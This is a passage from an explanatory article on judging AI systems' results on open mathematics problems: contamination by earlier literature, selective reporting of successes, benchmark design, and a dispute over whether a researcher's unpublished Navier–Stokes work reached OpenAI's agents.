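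These solutions can still depend on earlier work. The mathematician Terence Tao, cited by Adamczewski and Bloom in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describes contamination by earlier literature as a matter of degree. At one extreme, a model reproduces a published solution, while towards the other, it combines known results and techniques in ways that can count as legitimate research. It can be hard to judge where a solution falls on this scale, as Problem 2 illustrates.

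Published successes are also weak evidence of how often a system succeeds. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and got 372 results, a rate of roughly 9%. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list in advance, choosing 68 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. They gave each of five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem, and a system had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other systems solved none.

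*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses the same difficulty differently, by sampling conjectures at random from recent papers. A random sample better shows how systems do on typical open questions, whereas the Erdős list shows what they can do with problems an expert considers worthwhile.

Problems can also stop being open during a test. In the *EULER* study, people published solutions to nine of the tasks during the test period, and the agents solved four of those nine. The other nine problems in that count had no public solution then, so they are safer evidence against recall. Testers who use open problems should record when each system ran and check again afterwards for new solutions.

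### Can unpublished work reach a model through its users?

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

Live Science reported a dispute over credit that month. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that the prompts Buckmaster had entered into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

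The two sides are partly talking about different routes. The first is for a company to keep a user's prompts and train a model on them, which takes time and would have to be finished before the model tackled the problem. The second is for people at the company to hear that a method looks promising and direct their agents towards it, which could happen in a day without training on anyone's prompts.

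OpenAI's statement about the prompts addresses the first route, and its denial that it saw the work addresses part of the second. But someone can learn which method is promising without seeing a manuscript, and neither side's account establishes whether that happened. The instructions that the agents received would be better evidence, especially if they named a method. OpenAI has released such material selectively, providing the prompts for only ten of the 372 results in October.

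If Buckmaster is right, the agents still had to complete a proof that did not yet exist, so they could not have succeeded by recalling a finished answer. The case would resemble Problem 2, except that the borrowed idea was unpublished.

Zero data retention protects against the first route but not the second. First Proof addressed part of the second by having contributors to the June batch confirm that they would not work or consult for AI companies between March and September 2026. However, a contributor's colleagues, students and referees may also know the proof.
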